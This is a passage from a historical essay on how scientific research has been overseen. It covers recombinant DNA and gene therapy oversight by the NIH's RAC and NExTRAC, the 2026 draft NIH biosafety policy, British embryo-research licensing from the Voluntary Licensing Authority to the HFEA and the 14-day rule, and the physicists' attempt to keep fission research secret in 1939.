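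### Britain's workplace law

Britain covered private laboratories nationally without a new statute. At the end of 1976 the government set up the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group (GMAG), which advised on proposed experiments case by case. Its members included scientists, employers, representatives of the public, and trade unionists who spoke for laboratory staff. The RAC had no equivalent block of union seats.

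Like the RAC, GMAG could not punish anyone, but it worked alongside a regulator that could. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 already covered employers of every kind, and from August 1978, regulations under it required anyone planning genetic manipulation to notify both GMAG and the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace-safety regulator. The Executive's inspectors could enter a laboratory and prosecute its owner, whether it belonged to a university or a drug company.

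The United States had also passed a workplace safety law, in 1970. A lawyer at Asilomar had warned that officials might base a recombinant DNA rule on it, but they never did. Secrecy was a weakness of the British system. GMAG met in private, partly to protect commercial information, while anyone could attend most RAC meetings. In 1984 a new advisory committee under the Health and Safety Executive replaced GMAG.

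### How containment came down

In 1976 the RAC admitted that it was guessing about the hazards. It then relaxed the rules because of several kinds of evidence, some stronger than others.

Some of the evidence concerned the bacterium itself, *E. coli* K-12. Ephraim Anderson, the British scientist who had found the Berg letter pompous, had already published a study in which volunteers swallowed K-12 and it survived poorly in their intestines. In June 1977 specialists in infectious disease, the kind of experts Asilomar had lacked, met at Falmouth, Massachusetts. Their chairman, Sherwood Gorbach, reported broad agreement that inserting a piece of foreign DNA would not make K-12 capable of causing an epidemic. A gut bacterium needs several different traits to cause disease and spread, and K-12 had lost many of them during decades in the laboratory. However, their conclusion did not cover other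 hosts that biologists might want to use.

Biologists also discovered in 1977 that the genes of animals and plants are often interrupted by sequences that bacteria cannot remove. This made it less likely than the RAC had feared that a random fragment of human DNA would make *E. coli* produce a working human hormone.

In the most direct test, Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH put DNA from polyoma, a mouse virus related to SV40, into *E. coli* K-12. The experiment resembled the situation that had worried Robert Pollack in 1971, with mice in place of people. Mice made the test sensitive because a very small dose of the virus itself infects them. Those that ate the modified bacteria or were injected with them did not become infected, though Rowe and Martin had tested only one type of virus in one species.

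Nobody had results from this experiment until the end of the 1970s, partly because the Guidelines required the researchers to use a P4 laboratory. Fredrickson calls it a paradox that the precautions adopted at Asilomar made it harder to find out whether they were necessary.

In January 1980 NIH moved most K-12 experiments to the lowest containment level. In 1980 and 1981 the RAC considered proposals to abolish itself and turn the mandatory Guidelines into a voluntary code. Some scientists supported this, including David Baltimore and other Asilomar organisers. Fredrickson and the RAC's new chair, the former congressman Ray Thornton, kept the committee but continued to loosen its rules. By about 1982, according to Walters, local institutions handled the little oversight of laboratory work that remained.

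Walters estimates that Asilomar and the RAC together set recombinant DNA research back by two or three years at most. He admired the committee, so his estimate may be low, but it does include the delay from precautions that turned out to be unnecessary. The scientists could not have known in 1975 that they would be.

### Companies, field tests and the division of 1986

Companies began using recombinant DNA for large-scale production while the RAC was relaxing its rules for laboratories. No company had to submit its plans to the RAC, but Genentech and Eli Lilly, which were using bacteria to develop human insulin, did so. The committee had to decide whether to close its meetings when it discussed trade secrets. It also wrote safety standards for large-scale work. Fredrickson encouraged members to accept this role until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and other agencies could take over.

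The RAC was less suited to judging outdoor releases of modified organisms, because it had been designed to keep them inside laboratories. NIH had banned such releases in 1976 but later allowed exceptions. In 1983 it approved a University of California plan to spray potato plants with bacteria altered to reduce frost damage. The activist Jeremy Rifkin and his allies sued, and in 1984 a federal judge blocked the test because NIH had not properly assessed its environmental effects.

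In June 1986 the White House published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which divided oversight among agencies by type of product. FDA took drugs and most food, the Environmental Protection Agency took pesticides and many other uses of microbes, and the Department of Agriculture took crops and other organisms that might harm plants. NIH kept its Guidelines for research. White House officials assumed that existing laws were enough, because they thought a drug made with recombinant DNA posed the same kinds of risk as any other drug.

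For products, this closed most of the gap in oversight of private companies. A company that never took a federal grant still needed FDA approval to sell insulin. But Hammond (2020) complains in *The quiet death of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC)* that a private company can still devise its own biosafety rules for much of the genetic engineering in its laboratories, unless it works with one of the dangerous microbes or toxins on a federal list. Hammond was writing for Third World Network, which campaigns for stricter rules on biotechnology.

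### Gene therapy in public

The RAC's next major job was human gene therapy, which puts genetic material into a patient's cells to treat a disease. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried it on one patient in Italy and another in Israel, both with thalassaemia, an inherited blood disorder. According to the Institute of Medicine, he went abroad to avoid RAC oversight, and the treatment did not work.

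Fredrickson had a group of NIH employees investigate, and they found that Cline had broken both the Guidelines and the federal rules protecting people in research. NIH took action against his existing grants and restricted his access to new ones for three years. American inspectors could not have stopped Cline in Italy, but NIH could punish him at home because he depended on its money. Funding conditions would have given NIH less power over a researcher with a private backer.

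In 1982 a presidential commission on bioethics published *Splicing Life*, which rejected the most alarming views of human genetic engineering but recommended closer oversight. In response, NIH set up a RAC working group on gene therapy in 1984, with Walters as chair. A year later the group published its "Points to Consider", a list of more than 100 scientific and ethical questions for researchers to answer before a trial. It covered only treatments that alter ordinary body cells, so patients would not pass the changes on to their children. The group finished this work well before anyone submitted a trial for approval.

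The first study the RAC approved, in 1988, used a gene only to mark cells. Approval took longer than planned because the investigators hesitated to hand over safety data, fearing that disclosure would hurt their chances of publication. The first approved attempt to treat a patient began in September 1990, with a young girl whose immune system lacked an enzyme.

At this stage the RAC reviewed every trial in public. FDA also reviewed them, but in private, because the law protects information that companies submit. James Wilson, a gene therapy researcher at the University of Pennsylvania who was involved in ten presentations to the committee, recalls that the meetings could become theatrical, with reporters present and patients' families testifying. The RAC's public advice sometimes conflicted with FDA's confidential advice, and researchers had no easy way to reconcile the two, which delayed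 their trials.

In 1995 NIH and FDA agreed that FDA would take main responsibility for reviewing trials. The following year NIH's director, Harold Varmus, proposed abolishing the RAC. NIH argued that it had always given up oversight of recombinant DNA as each part of the field matured. Members of the public objected, as did scientific groups including the American Society for Microbiology, which had fought Kennedy's commission two decades earlier. NIH kept the committee but removed its power to approve trials. Researchers covered by the Guidelines still had to submit their plans, and the RAC chose the more novel or troubling ones for public discussion.

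This arrangement covered more private work than one would expect from its legal basis. Companies usually need hospitals to run their trials, and a hospital that took NIH money for recombinant DNA research had to follow the Guidelines no matter who sponsored the trial. An NIH official told the Institute of Medicine's staff in 2013 that very few gene therapy trials escaped the RAC's initial review. Companies can, however, run laboratory experiments in-house without going through an institution bound by the Guidelines.

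### Jesse Gelsinger

In September 1999, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. He had a mild case of ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency, a liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood, and existing treatment controlled it fairly well. The researchers gave him a modified cold virus carrying a working copy of the gene, and he had a severe immune reaction. The trial was an early test of safety, so neither he nor the researchers expected it to cure him.

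Investigators later found that the Pennsylvania team had not promptly told FDA about signs of liver damage in earlier participants, and that FDA had not shared enough information with NIH and the RAC. Some of those responsible for the trial also had financial conflicts of interest. When NIH asked other researchers using the same type of virus to check their records, they sent in 691 reports of serious adverse events (illnesses, injuries or deaths during a trial, whether or not the treatment caused them). They had previously reported only 39 of these to NIH as its rules required.

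The RAC's openness could not help if researchers did not report adverse events to it. NIH relied on them to do so and had no inspectors to check their reports against hospital records. FDA could halt a trial, but it kept its information confidential.

The two agencies responded by building a shared database of gene therapy trials, part of it open to the public. NIH moved the RAC's review ahead of approval by local committees, so that those committees could use its advice. RAC members later began examining safety reports from all the trials together. Congress held hearings but did not pass a law.

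The difference in power became clearer after children in European gene therapy trials for a severe immune disorder developed leukaemia. In 2003, FDA halted 27 American trials, according to Baylor College of Medicine's *The gene therapy watchers*. The RAC could have discussed the danger and advised a halt, but not ordered one.

### Narrowing the review

By 2013 NIH was asking whether gene therapy still needed special treatment. It commissioned a study from the Institute of Medicine, whose committee concluded that many of the worries behind the RAC had eased. The committee's chair and two staff members summarised the reasoning in a medical journal article, *Future Oversight of Recombinant DNA Research* (Gostin, Altevogt and Pope, 2014). Only about 20 percent of the trials submitted to NIH were then going to public review. The review was officially advisory, but in practice researchers could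 not start without it. Gostin, Altevogt and Pope argued that it rarely added anything to the work of FDA and the local committees and caused significant delays.

The committee did not recommend abolishing public review. It proposed keeping it for trials that other bodies could not adequately assess and that met at least one of three conditions:

- the trial used a new vector, genetic material or delivery method for the first time in people, so that the risks were unknown;
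- the safety evidence came from a new laboratory or animal model that nobody had validated;
- the vector, gene or delivery method might be toxic in ways that were not widely known.

NIH's director could also send a trial to the RAC because of wider social or ethical concerns. The committee wanted the director to select the trials after consulting local committees, so RAC members would no longer choose which ones to discuss.

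NIH adopted a version of this in 2016, and the share of trials that went to public review fell to about 1 percent. RAC members could no longer choose which trials to review, and one person who commented on NIH's later proposals pointed out that they might have picked more. The low share is therefore weak evidence that few trials still needed review or that the committee had little value.

### The argument over ending it

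In August 2018 NIH's director, Francis Collins, and FDA's commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, proposed ending the RAC's review of gene therapy. They argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the field no longer needed special oversight. By then FDA had more than 700 open applications for gene therapy trials and had begun approving treatments for sale.

NIH received 43 comments on the plan and put it into effect in April 2019. NIH (2019) gave duplication as its main reason. Unlike researchers in other fields, gene therapy researchers had to send the same trial plans, annual reports and safety reports to two agencies. NIH acknowledged that clinical research always carries risk but saw too little evidence to justify oversight that applied to gene therapy alone.

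Wilson agreed, even though he called himself a loyal fan of the RAC. He had led the trial in which Gelsinger died, so he knew the subject well but also had a stake in it. His one serious regret was the loss of shared data. Different gene therapies often use the same virus as a vector, so a bad result in one trial can warn researchers running another. The RAC had made early results public, but FDA cannot, and companies were replacing universities as the main developers. NIH confirmed in its notice that it would stop updating the shared database built after Gelsinger's death.

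Gelsinger's father was among those who asked NIH to keep the reviews. Other critics thought the local institutional biosafety committees (IBCs), which assess a trial's biological hazards, would struggle without a national body to consult. Some commenters doubted that every IBC had the necessary expertise. NIH replied that IBCs had always been responsible for these assessments and could bring in outside specialists.

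Hammond objected that the RAC had also been a place to take difficult questions about laboratory biosafety, a role NIH removed from the Guidelines at the same time. The duplication argument does not apply to that role, because FDA reviews drugs and trials and could not take over questions about an experiment that would never lead to a treatment. NIH promised to consult experts when needed, but an IBC member who disagreed with colleagues no longer had a standing committee to appeal to.

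Hammond also doubted that universities feared NIH. Some IBCs had failed to meet for years while their institutions did federally funded work, yet by his account NIH had never cut off an institution's recombinant DNA funding in more than 40 years. NIH had punished an individual, Cline, but taking money from a whole university is a much larger step, and NIH would be penalising an institution that it had chosen to fund and whose professors sat on its committees. Walters saw the same theoretical problem in having one agency both fund and oversee research, but he thought the arrangement had worked reasonably well in the 1970s.

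The deeper disagreement was about the RAC's purpose. If it existed to protect patients from unsafe trials, FDA could do the job better, because it had the power to reject them. But FDA judges whether a treatment is safe and effective, and cannot reject one because people find it morally troubling. Larisa Rudenko, who used to work at FDA, told a public meeting in December 2019 that many comments the agency received were about values, which it could not consider. According to NIH's *NExTRAC Meeting Minutes* (2019), she added that people often end up arguing about safety instead.

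In *Balancing Progress and Precautions with Emerging Biotechnologies*, Cargill (2026) argues that the loss of national guidance, monitoring and review in the 2019 changes has worrying implications for ethical oversight of animal-to-human organ transplants and other new biotechnologies. An animal organ could carry an infection that spreads from the patient to family members, who never agreed to take part in a trial. Cargill does not ask for formal regulations, which she considers too inflexible while the risks are uncertain.

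Her case for public discussion is stronger than her case for restoring the old RAC. Animal organs are not a form of recombinant DNA, although surgeons now often use organs from genetically modified pigs. A committee defined by one laboratory technique would be an awkward place to discuss transplants, brain implants or many other new technologies. An open committee that only gives advice need not delay a trial, so the complaint about duplication is a stronger objection to compulsory review than to discussion.

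Two former RAC members, Kahn and Mastroianni, took a position between the camps in *Sunset on the RAC*. They thought it might well be time to end the RAC's oversight, but objected that nobody had set criteria for when special oversight of a technology should end. They warned that people would be more reluctant to accept such oversight for the next technology if they had no idea when it would end. NIH had tried to abolish the RAC in 1996, narrowed its work in 2016 and ended its reviews in 2019, each time after another argument about whether gene therapy was still new.

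### NExTRAC, 2019 to 2025

NIH renamed the RAC the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee, or NExTRAC, which first met under its new name in December 2019. It advised the director on new biotechnologies in general and did not review individual experiments. Collins opened the first meeting with a list of questions, including how to know when an emerging biotechnology has emerged.

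Over the next few years NExTRAC worked on subjects such as gene drives, which make a genetic change spread through a wild population faster than ordinary inheritance. At its first meeting it identified animal organ transplants as a possible subject, but it never took them up. It met roughly twice a year, so it could cover only a few of the technologies within its remit.

In May 2025 NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, emailed members to say that the committee would close. They met for the last time on September 29, for two hours online. NIH's *NExTRAC Meeting Agenda* (2025) begins with a "recognition of NExTRAC accomplishments", followed by a draft report on involving the public in clinical research. Bhattacharya praised the report for addressing one of his priorities, rebuilding public trust, according to a news story that the Center for Genetics and Society reposted. Some members were confused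 to hear this at their final meeting.

The decision seems to have had little to do with biotechnology. The health department closed 75 of its advisory committees in 2025, and Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, counts 49 of them at NIH. Michigan Public's *The U.S. relied on these science advisers* (2026) reports an analysis in *Nature* that found more than 100 federal science committees have closed under the second Trump administration. Congress had never required NIH to have a RAC or a NExTRAC, so NIH was free to create the committee in 1974 and reshape it as science changed, and a later director was free to close it by email.

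### The 2026 draft Biosafety Policy

The Guidelines have lasted longer than the committee that wrote them, but NIH now plans to replace them. Bhattacharya announced a rewrite on September 9, 2025, shortly before NExTRAC's last meeting. Bhattacharya (2025) argued in *NIH Launches Initiative to Modernize and Strengthen Biosafety Oversight* that the existing rules missed hazards that did not involve recombinant DNA and required needless paperwork for some work that did. The Guidelines focus on work such as adding a gene to a harmless bacterium, though a dangerous natural virus may deserve more attention.

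NIH published the draft on August 19, 2026. A separate federal policy, which grew out of a May 2025 executive order, deals with the most dangerous experiments on pathogens. These are the main changes the draft would make:

| | Current Guidelines | Draft policy |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | Recombinant and synthetic genetic material | Natural microbes that cause human disease, genetically modified cells and organisms other than plants, toxins and prions |
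| Institutions | Those with NIH support for recombinant or synthetic DNA research | Those with any NIH funding |
| Registration | Institution registers its IBC and updates the details every year | Institution signs a written assurance, which NIH must approve at least every four years |
| Accident reports | Anyone can request them under freedom of information law | Institution must post them on its website |
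| Low-risk work | No delegation of IBC reviews | One IBC member, or a small group, can approve some work for the whole committee |

An institution would normally have to notify NIH of a serious incident within 24 hours and send a full report within 30 days. Serious incidents include infections that staff may have caught in the laboratory and any release that could endanger the community. The draft also proposes a national centre where institutions could report near-misses in confidence. NIH could not use such a report to punish the institution unless the incident had infected someone or released something into the environment. These protections are meant to address the weakness that Gelsinger's death exposed, since people who fear punishment have a reason to keep quiet.

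Publishing accident reports would let journalists, neighbours and rival scientists do some of the checking that NIH has never had the staff or inclination for. It would work only if institutions recorded their accidents honestly, and they could remove some information before posting the reports.

Under the draft, NIH itself would decide how to contain new or unfamiliar microbes when the standard federal manual gives no guidance. Under the 1976 system, the RAC would have debated many such questions in public. The draft assigns duties to institutions, IBCs, investigators and NIH, but none to a national advisory committee. Each IBC would still need at least two members from outside the institution, and NIH encourages IBCs to open their meetings to the public.

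The legal position is almost the same as it was in 1976. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) describes the policy as a condition of funding, with possible penalties ranging from extra terms on a grant to its termination. Compliance would be voluntary for anyone outside the funding system. NIH's *Biosafety Now Summary* (2026) records that Biosafety Now, a campaign group, had asked for a policy that applied to everyone and for Congress to write it into law. NIH could not do either on its own authority.

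Comments closed on October 19, 2026. NIH appears not to have issued a final version by early December, and the new policy would take effect six months after NIH issues one. Until then, the amended Guidelines apply.

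## British embryo research: from a voluntary licensing body to a statutory authority

In July 1978 Louise Brown was the first baby born through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body and place the embryo in the womb. In 1990 Parliament made it a crime to create or use a human embryo outside the body without a licence. For the five years before that, a voluntary body had issued licences that had no legal force.

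The order of events differs from the American DNA case, where scientists drafted the rules and a government agency took them over. In Britain, a government inquiry designed the licensing system, the medical profession set it up, and Parliament then legislated.

The profession had been wary of IVF at first. In 1971 the physiologist Robert Edwards and the gynaecologist Patrick Steptoe asked the Medical Research Council (MRC), which distributes government money for medical research, to support their work. *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD* (Theodosiou and Johnson, 2011) shows from the council's archives that it refused because it considered it unethical to transfer IVF embryos to women without satisfactory evidence that the babies would face no extra risk of abnormality. Edwards and Steptoe carried on without the council's money, so a funding condition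 of the American kind would not have stopped them. After Louise Brown was born healthy, the MRC reconsidered and in 1982 decided to fund IVF research.

### The Warnock committee

The same year, the government appointed a committee of inquiry chaired by the moral philosopher Mary Warnock. Its members included a judge, a social worker, a professor of theology, the chair of a health authority and several doctors (*Warnock Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology*, 1984). The early RAC, by contrast, consisted almost entirely of scientists. Anne McLaren, who ran an MRC research unit on mammalian development, argued for embryo research as a member of the Warnock committee.

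The mix suited the problem. People objected to what researchers might do to the embryo itself, not to a risk of epidemics. Biologists have no special authority on whether such research is right. When the committee met on 9 November 1983 to discuss embryo research, it had an analysis of the letters it had received, which showed that opponents of IVF, embryo research and surrogacy outnumbered supporters by 50 to one, according to the British Academy's *How the conversation around IVF has changed over 50 years*.

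The committee nevertheless recommended allowing research. Its report, published in July 1984, made 63 recommendations, including some legal protection for embryos, a new statutory body to license both fertility treatment and research, and a ban on keeping any embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation, not counting time spent frozen.

At about 14 days a faint line, the primitive streak, appears on the embryo and marks where the head-to-tail axis of the body will form. The committee had to decide that this landmark mattered morally. It did so without settling whether an embryo is a person, which annoyed its critics. The Conservative MP Bernard Braine asked "Why 14 days?" in a debate recorded in Hansard (1988), the official record of Parliament. Some committee members, led by the neurologist John Marshall, had also signed a dissent opposing all experiments on embryos.

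Braine reasonably argued that no fact about embryos makes research wrong on the fifteenth day and acceptable on the thirteenth. But the 14-day rule was practical because an inspector could check it by counting days. A limit based on when an embryo becomes an individual would have left each laboratory to decide when that happens.

### The Voluntary Licensing Authority

The MRC and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists (RCOG), the professional body for the doctors who offered IVF, founded the Voluntary Licensing Authority (VLA) in March 1985, before Parliament had passed a statute. Mary Donaldson, a former Lord Mayor of London, chaired it, and its members included other lay people as well as doctors and scientists. British biologists had already worked with a similarly mixed advisory group on genetic manipulation, but the VLA licensed clinics as well as experiments.

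According to an archive record, AIM25's *Joint Medical Research Council and RCOG Voluntary Licensing Authority*, a centre applied for a licence and described any research it wanted to do. Members of the authority visited the centre, and the VLA then decided whether to grant the licence. The VLA worked from MRC premises and published guidelines for the centres. It was cheap to run, costing £82,000 in its first year, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1986). The RCOG agreed to contribute a share, but the MRC paid out of its government grant, so taxpayers funded much of a system that the profession ran for itself.

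Ministers also relied on the VLA, as the government had no regulations of its own. When an MP asked in December 1986 about the licensing regulations for embryo research, the health minister, Tony Newton, referred him to the VLA's guidelines, as Hansard's *Embryonic research* (1986) records.

A clinic that lost its licence for refusing to cooperate, or never applied for one, could go on treating patients legally. The MRC could presumably put pressure on researchers who wanted its grants, but much IVF was private, and clinics funded by their patients did not need the MRC's money. Jo Richardson, a Labour MP, told the Commons in 1988 that three of her constituents had remortgaged their homes to pay for infertility treatment.

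Richardson had welcomed the VLA as a sign that doctors were acting responsibly, but by 1988 she thought its record showed that the profession was "unable to impose objective controls on some of its members". She did not name the doctors, but she supported embryo research and belonged to the main group campaigning for it, so she had little reason to invent problems. In October 1989 another Labour MP, Harriet Harman, asked the government which clinics had had their licences withdrawn or suspended, and why (Hansard, 1989). These exchanges suggest that some doctors resisted the VLA, but they are weak evidence of how many did or what they did.

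### A trial run or a defence against a ban

The HFEA, which replaced the VLA, describes it in *IVF regulation ensuring safe and ethical treatment* as a voluntary body that provided interim oversight between the Warnock report and the statute. A more suspicious account is that scientists set up the VLA to protect their research from Parliament.

On 5 December 1984 Enoch Powell, an Ulster Unionist MP, introduced the Unborn Children (Protection) Bill. The prime minister told constituents in Thatcher (1985), *Reply from the Rt Hon Mrs Margaret Thatcher MP to constituents*, that doctors would need the health secretary's permission for each woman they treated with IVF, and that nobody could use human embryos for research. The bill would also have rejected the independent licensing authority that Warnock wanted. On 15 February 1985 the Commons backed it by 238 votes to 66. According to the Spectator's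 *Notes* (1985), the vote had probably destroyed the Warnock report's chances of becoming the basis of a comprehensive law.

The VLA opened a few weeks later, but the MRC's files show that it was planned before Powell's bill. On 31 October 1984, most of the peers who debated the Warnock report spoke against embryo research. Six days later an MRC official, Joan Box, told a senior colleague in a memo that the council's advisers had drafted a proposal for "voluntary interim licensing arrangements" with the RCOG. She added that Norman Fowler, the minister responsible for health, was worried about pressure for a moratorium and was considering asking the two bodies to regulate themselves urgently. On 13 November, three weeks before Powell's bill, four senior figures, including McLaren and the head of the MRC, agreed to recommend the VLA.

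So the memo supports both accounts. The planned body was "interim", which implies that a permanent one would follow, and everyone involved was also trying to prevent a ban. Fowler's part complicates the suspicious version, because a minister was seeking self-regulation while scientists were offering it. (Johnson, who co-wrote the history that describes the memo, was among the embryologists lobbying Parliament at the time, but his account hardly hides their motives.)

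The VLA's later actions fit the trial-run account better. In 1986 the government asked for views on a statutory licensing authority, and 70 percent of respondents, including the VLA, were in favour. An industry or profession that sets up a voluntary body only to keep the state away doesn't usually ask the state to take over. However, a law that licensed research would also have been the best protection against a law that banned it, so the VLA's support for a statute does not prove that its founders had stopped thinking defensively. By the end of 1988 the VLA had renamed itself the Interim Licensing Authority, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *How Did We Get Here?*, an account of a talk by Peter Braude, one of the scientists who had fought Powell's bill.

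The VLA did little to defend embryo research at first. Newspapers reported its creation on 23 January 1985, and three weeks later MPs voted for Powell's bill by a large margin. The bill failed because opponents made long speeches until it ran out of time.

Scientists also had to win support for embryo research, and their best argument was that it could help prevent inherited disease. If doctors could test an embryo's genes before placing it in the womb, some couples could avoid a choice between a late abortion and a child with a fatal illness. In an April 1985 poll, support for embryo research rose from 32 to 51 percent when interviewers asked about research that would help eliminate genetic diseases. Powell himself approved of such testing, which upset some of his allies, and he demanded to see the research projects that supposedly made his bill harmful. Theodosiou and Johnson argue that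 this challenge helped push scientists to do the research.

Braine told the Commons in 1988 that embryos so young could reveal nothing useful about genetic disorders. Two years later a team at Hammersmith Hospital in London, led by Robert Winston, announced pregnancies from embryos it had tested three days after fertilisation. The test identified only the embryos' sex, but that was enough to help families avoid diseases that mainly affect boys. The announcement came five days before the decisive Commons vote, and Winston thought it had changed opinion in Parliament. He was not a neutral judge, but Braude gives it similar weight.

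### What Parliament kept and what it changed

The government refused to take a side on embryo research. The bill it eventually introduced contained two versions of the clause on research, one banning it and one allowing it under licence. Most members were free to vote as they wished, and the licensing version passed. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act became law in November 1990, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) began work in 1991.

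Parliament kept the basic method that the VLA had been using, with visits to centres and separate approval of research projects. It also kept Warnock's 14-day limit. Much of the rest was new:

| | VLA | HFEA |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Agreement between the MRC and RCOG | Act of Parliament |
| Who needs a licence | IVF centres and researchers willing to apply | Anyone who creates, keeps or uses embryos outside the body, and clinics that use donated eggs or sperm |
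| Membership | Doctors, scientists and lay people | A lay majority, with ministers making the appointments |
| Penalty for unlicensed work | Damage to reputation, possibly to funding | Prosecution |
| Money | Mainly the MRC's government grant | Licence fees and public money |

Under the Act, unlicensed work on embryos is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison, and keeping an embryo past the limit is punishable by up to ten.

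MPs argued at length over who should sit on the authority and how much control ministers should have over it. Braine pointed out that the Home Secretary answered to Parliament for experiments on animals, and wanted at least as much ministerial responsibility for human embryos. Newton replied that ministers would appoint and dismiss members but should not overrule their licensing decisions. Opponents of research wanted some members, including some of the scientists, to share their view. Richardson thought this would split the authority into factions, and that once Parliament had decided to allow research, the members' job was to apply that decision. The authority still has a lay majority. *Authority meeting* (2025), a set of HFEA board papers, includes minutes that list eight lay members and five professional members as attending the July 2025 meeting.

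In its first year the HFEA received applications from 157 centres and refused licences at four, two for clinics and two for research projects, according to The Independent's *Sub-standard fertility clinics refused licences* (1992). So few refusals might mean that the VLA had already raised standards, or that the new regulator was lenient with established clinics. But a clinic that was refused a licence could no longer continue without one.

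Arguments about independence continued after the HFEA gained legal power. In 1995 the MP Robert Spink noted that licence fees would supply about 70 percent of its income the following year, and suggested that this put "the gamekeeper a little too close to the poacher" (Hansard, 1995). The VLA had depended less on clinics for money, though it was much closer to the profession in other ways.

Clinics could also use the law against the regulator. The HFEA once required every IVF clinic, as a condition of its licence, to aim to keep multiple births to no more than 10 percent of live births, because twins and triplets face greater risks. Two London clinics challenged the condition in court for two years, and the HFEA removed it. In an article for the Progress Educational Trust, the HFEA said it was keeping the target as a policy, which meant relying on persuasion on this issue, as the VLA had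 done.

### A new voluntary code for embryo models

Since the 1990 Act, which regulates embryos, biologists have learned to use stem cells to make embryo models that imitate parts of early human development. British law does not explicitly cover these models. Scientists' uncertainty about what they were allowed to do held back research, according to the Babraham Institute's *Pioneering Code of Practice released for use of stem cell-based embryo models* (2024).

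In July 2024 a working group of biologists, lawyers and ethicists published a voluntary code. The University of Cambridge led the work with the Progress Educational Trust, a charity that grew out of the 1985 campaign against Powell's bill. Part of the same community was again writing rules before Parliament did, but this time no bill threatened to ban the work.

An oversight committee reviews each proposed project, as VLA members once did. Researchers may not place a model in the womb of a woman or an animal, or let one develop into a viable organism in the laboratory, as pharmaphorum's *UK gets guidance on synthetic human embryos for research* reports. The code sets no single time limit because models develop differently, so researchers have to justify how long they plan to grow each one. This makes the code more flexible than the 14-day rule but harder for an outsider to check. Ignoring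 the code would not in itself break the 1990 Act.

In the Francis Crick Institute's *Researchers develop pioneering Code of Practice* (2024), developmental biologist Naomi Moris calls the code a likely first step towards more formal guidelines. According to the University of Cambridge, participants in a public dialogue that informed the code were excited about the research but strongly supported oversight.

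### From 14 days to 30?

For about its first 25 years, the 14-day limit had almost no effect on research, because nobody could keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory that long. That changed about ten years ago. Researchers now have to stop at the legal limit, and many want to study the following two weeks, when the first organs begin to form and many congenital disorders arise. From about 28 days of development, they can use tissue that women donate after a miscarriage or an abortion.

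In December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026), an independent British ethics body, recommended raising the legal limit for embryo research from 14 to 30 days. Researchers who wanted to go beyond 14 days would have to justify a specific limit for their project, and the HFEA would approve, monitor and enforce that limit as a licence condition. The HFEA had already called for the 14-day limit to be reassessed.

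The review took 18 months and included discussions with 110 members of the public, according to 许 (2026), in *伦理机构建议英国放宽人类胚胎体外培养限制至30天*, a Chinese account of coverage in *Science*. The working group considered options from a complete ban on embryo research to removing the statutory limit and letting the regulator decide each case. Some scientists had proposed 28 days. The group preferred 30 days because researchers would have a better chance of seeing the final closure of the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord. It also considered 56 days, but the public was less supportive. Its chair, Sarah Devaney of the University of Manchester, thought a fixed limit had done much to win public trust.

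Benjamin Hurlbut, who has also criticised Asilomar, objects that useful discoveries do not justify giving up an ethical boundary. He points out that doctors may not destroy groups of neurons in a living person's brain, even if the person consents and the experiment is certain to produce valuable knowledge. His comparison will persuade only people who already think a three-week-old embryo has a moral claim similar to a living person's, a question the Warnock committee left open. The Christian Institute, a campaign group that holds this view, called the proposal a "moral outrage".

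The HFEA cannot extend the limit itself, because Parliament put the number in the Act. This has stopped the experts who apply the rule from gradually loosening it, as experts did with the NIH Guidelines, but it has also made revision slow. A former chair of the HFEA told the House of Lords in June 2026 that Britain could be proud of being the first to regulate IVF but risked falling behind (Hansard, *Fertility Treatment Regulation*, 2026). It is not yet clear whether legislators will take up the Nuffield Council's proposal.

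## Nuclear fission: scientists' secrecy and the state's takeover, 1939 to 1950

In 1939 and 1940 physicists tried twice to keep research on nuclear fission from Germany. The first agreement collapsed within weeks because one laboratory in Paris refused to join. Under the second, journals held back new American results. The state then took over the whole field, and by 1946 federal law required secrecy about atomic energy.

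In fission, a neutron hits a heavy nucleus, such as uranium's, and splits it, releasing a great deal of energy and a few more neutrons. If on average one of those neutrons splits another nucleus, the reaction sustains itself, and if more than one does, it grows. Slow neutrons split uranium more readily, so most reactors need a moderator, a material such as graphite or heavy water that slows neutrons without absorbing many. When news of fission reached the United States from Europe in January 1939, nobody had yet shown that it released any neutrons.

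### Szilard's appeal to Paris

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis and was living in New York without a job, had been thinking about chain reactions since 1933. If fission released neutrons, he wanted to keep that from the Germans, and he took the idea to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that Fermi considered a chain reaction a remote possibility, with a chance of about ten percent. Their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that ten percent was not remote if it meant they might die of it.

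On February 2 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, whose group was likely to look for the neutrons too. He warned that bombs might be possible and said he would cable if the Americans agreed to stop publishing. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot-Curie but did not mention secrecy, as Weart found in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), a history based on the physicists' papers and on interviews. When no cable came for weeks, the French assumed the idea had been dropped, and in mid-March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

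By then two teams at Columbia, one of them Szilard's, had found the same thing. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on March 16, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Fermi believed scientists had a duty to publish, but he went along with the majority, and the journal held the papers back. When the French report appeared, Fermi thought there was nothing left to hide. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which would show whether a chain reaction was likely.

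On March 31 Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris to propose that journals delay printing physicists' papers. Physicists would still submit them as usual, so that the date of receipt would prove who had been first. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised their support. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr doubted that the plan would work but agreed to cooperate, and a rival group in Washington promised to withhold its future papers.

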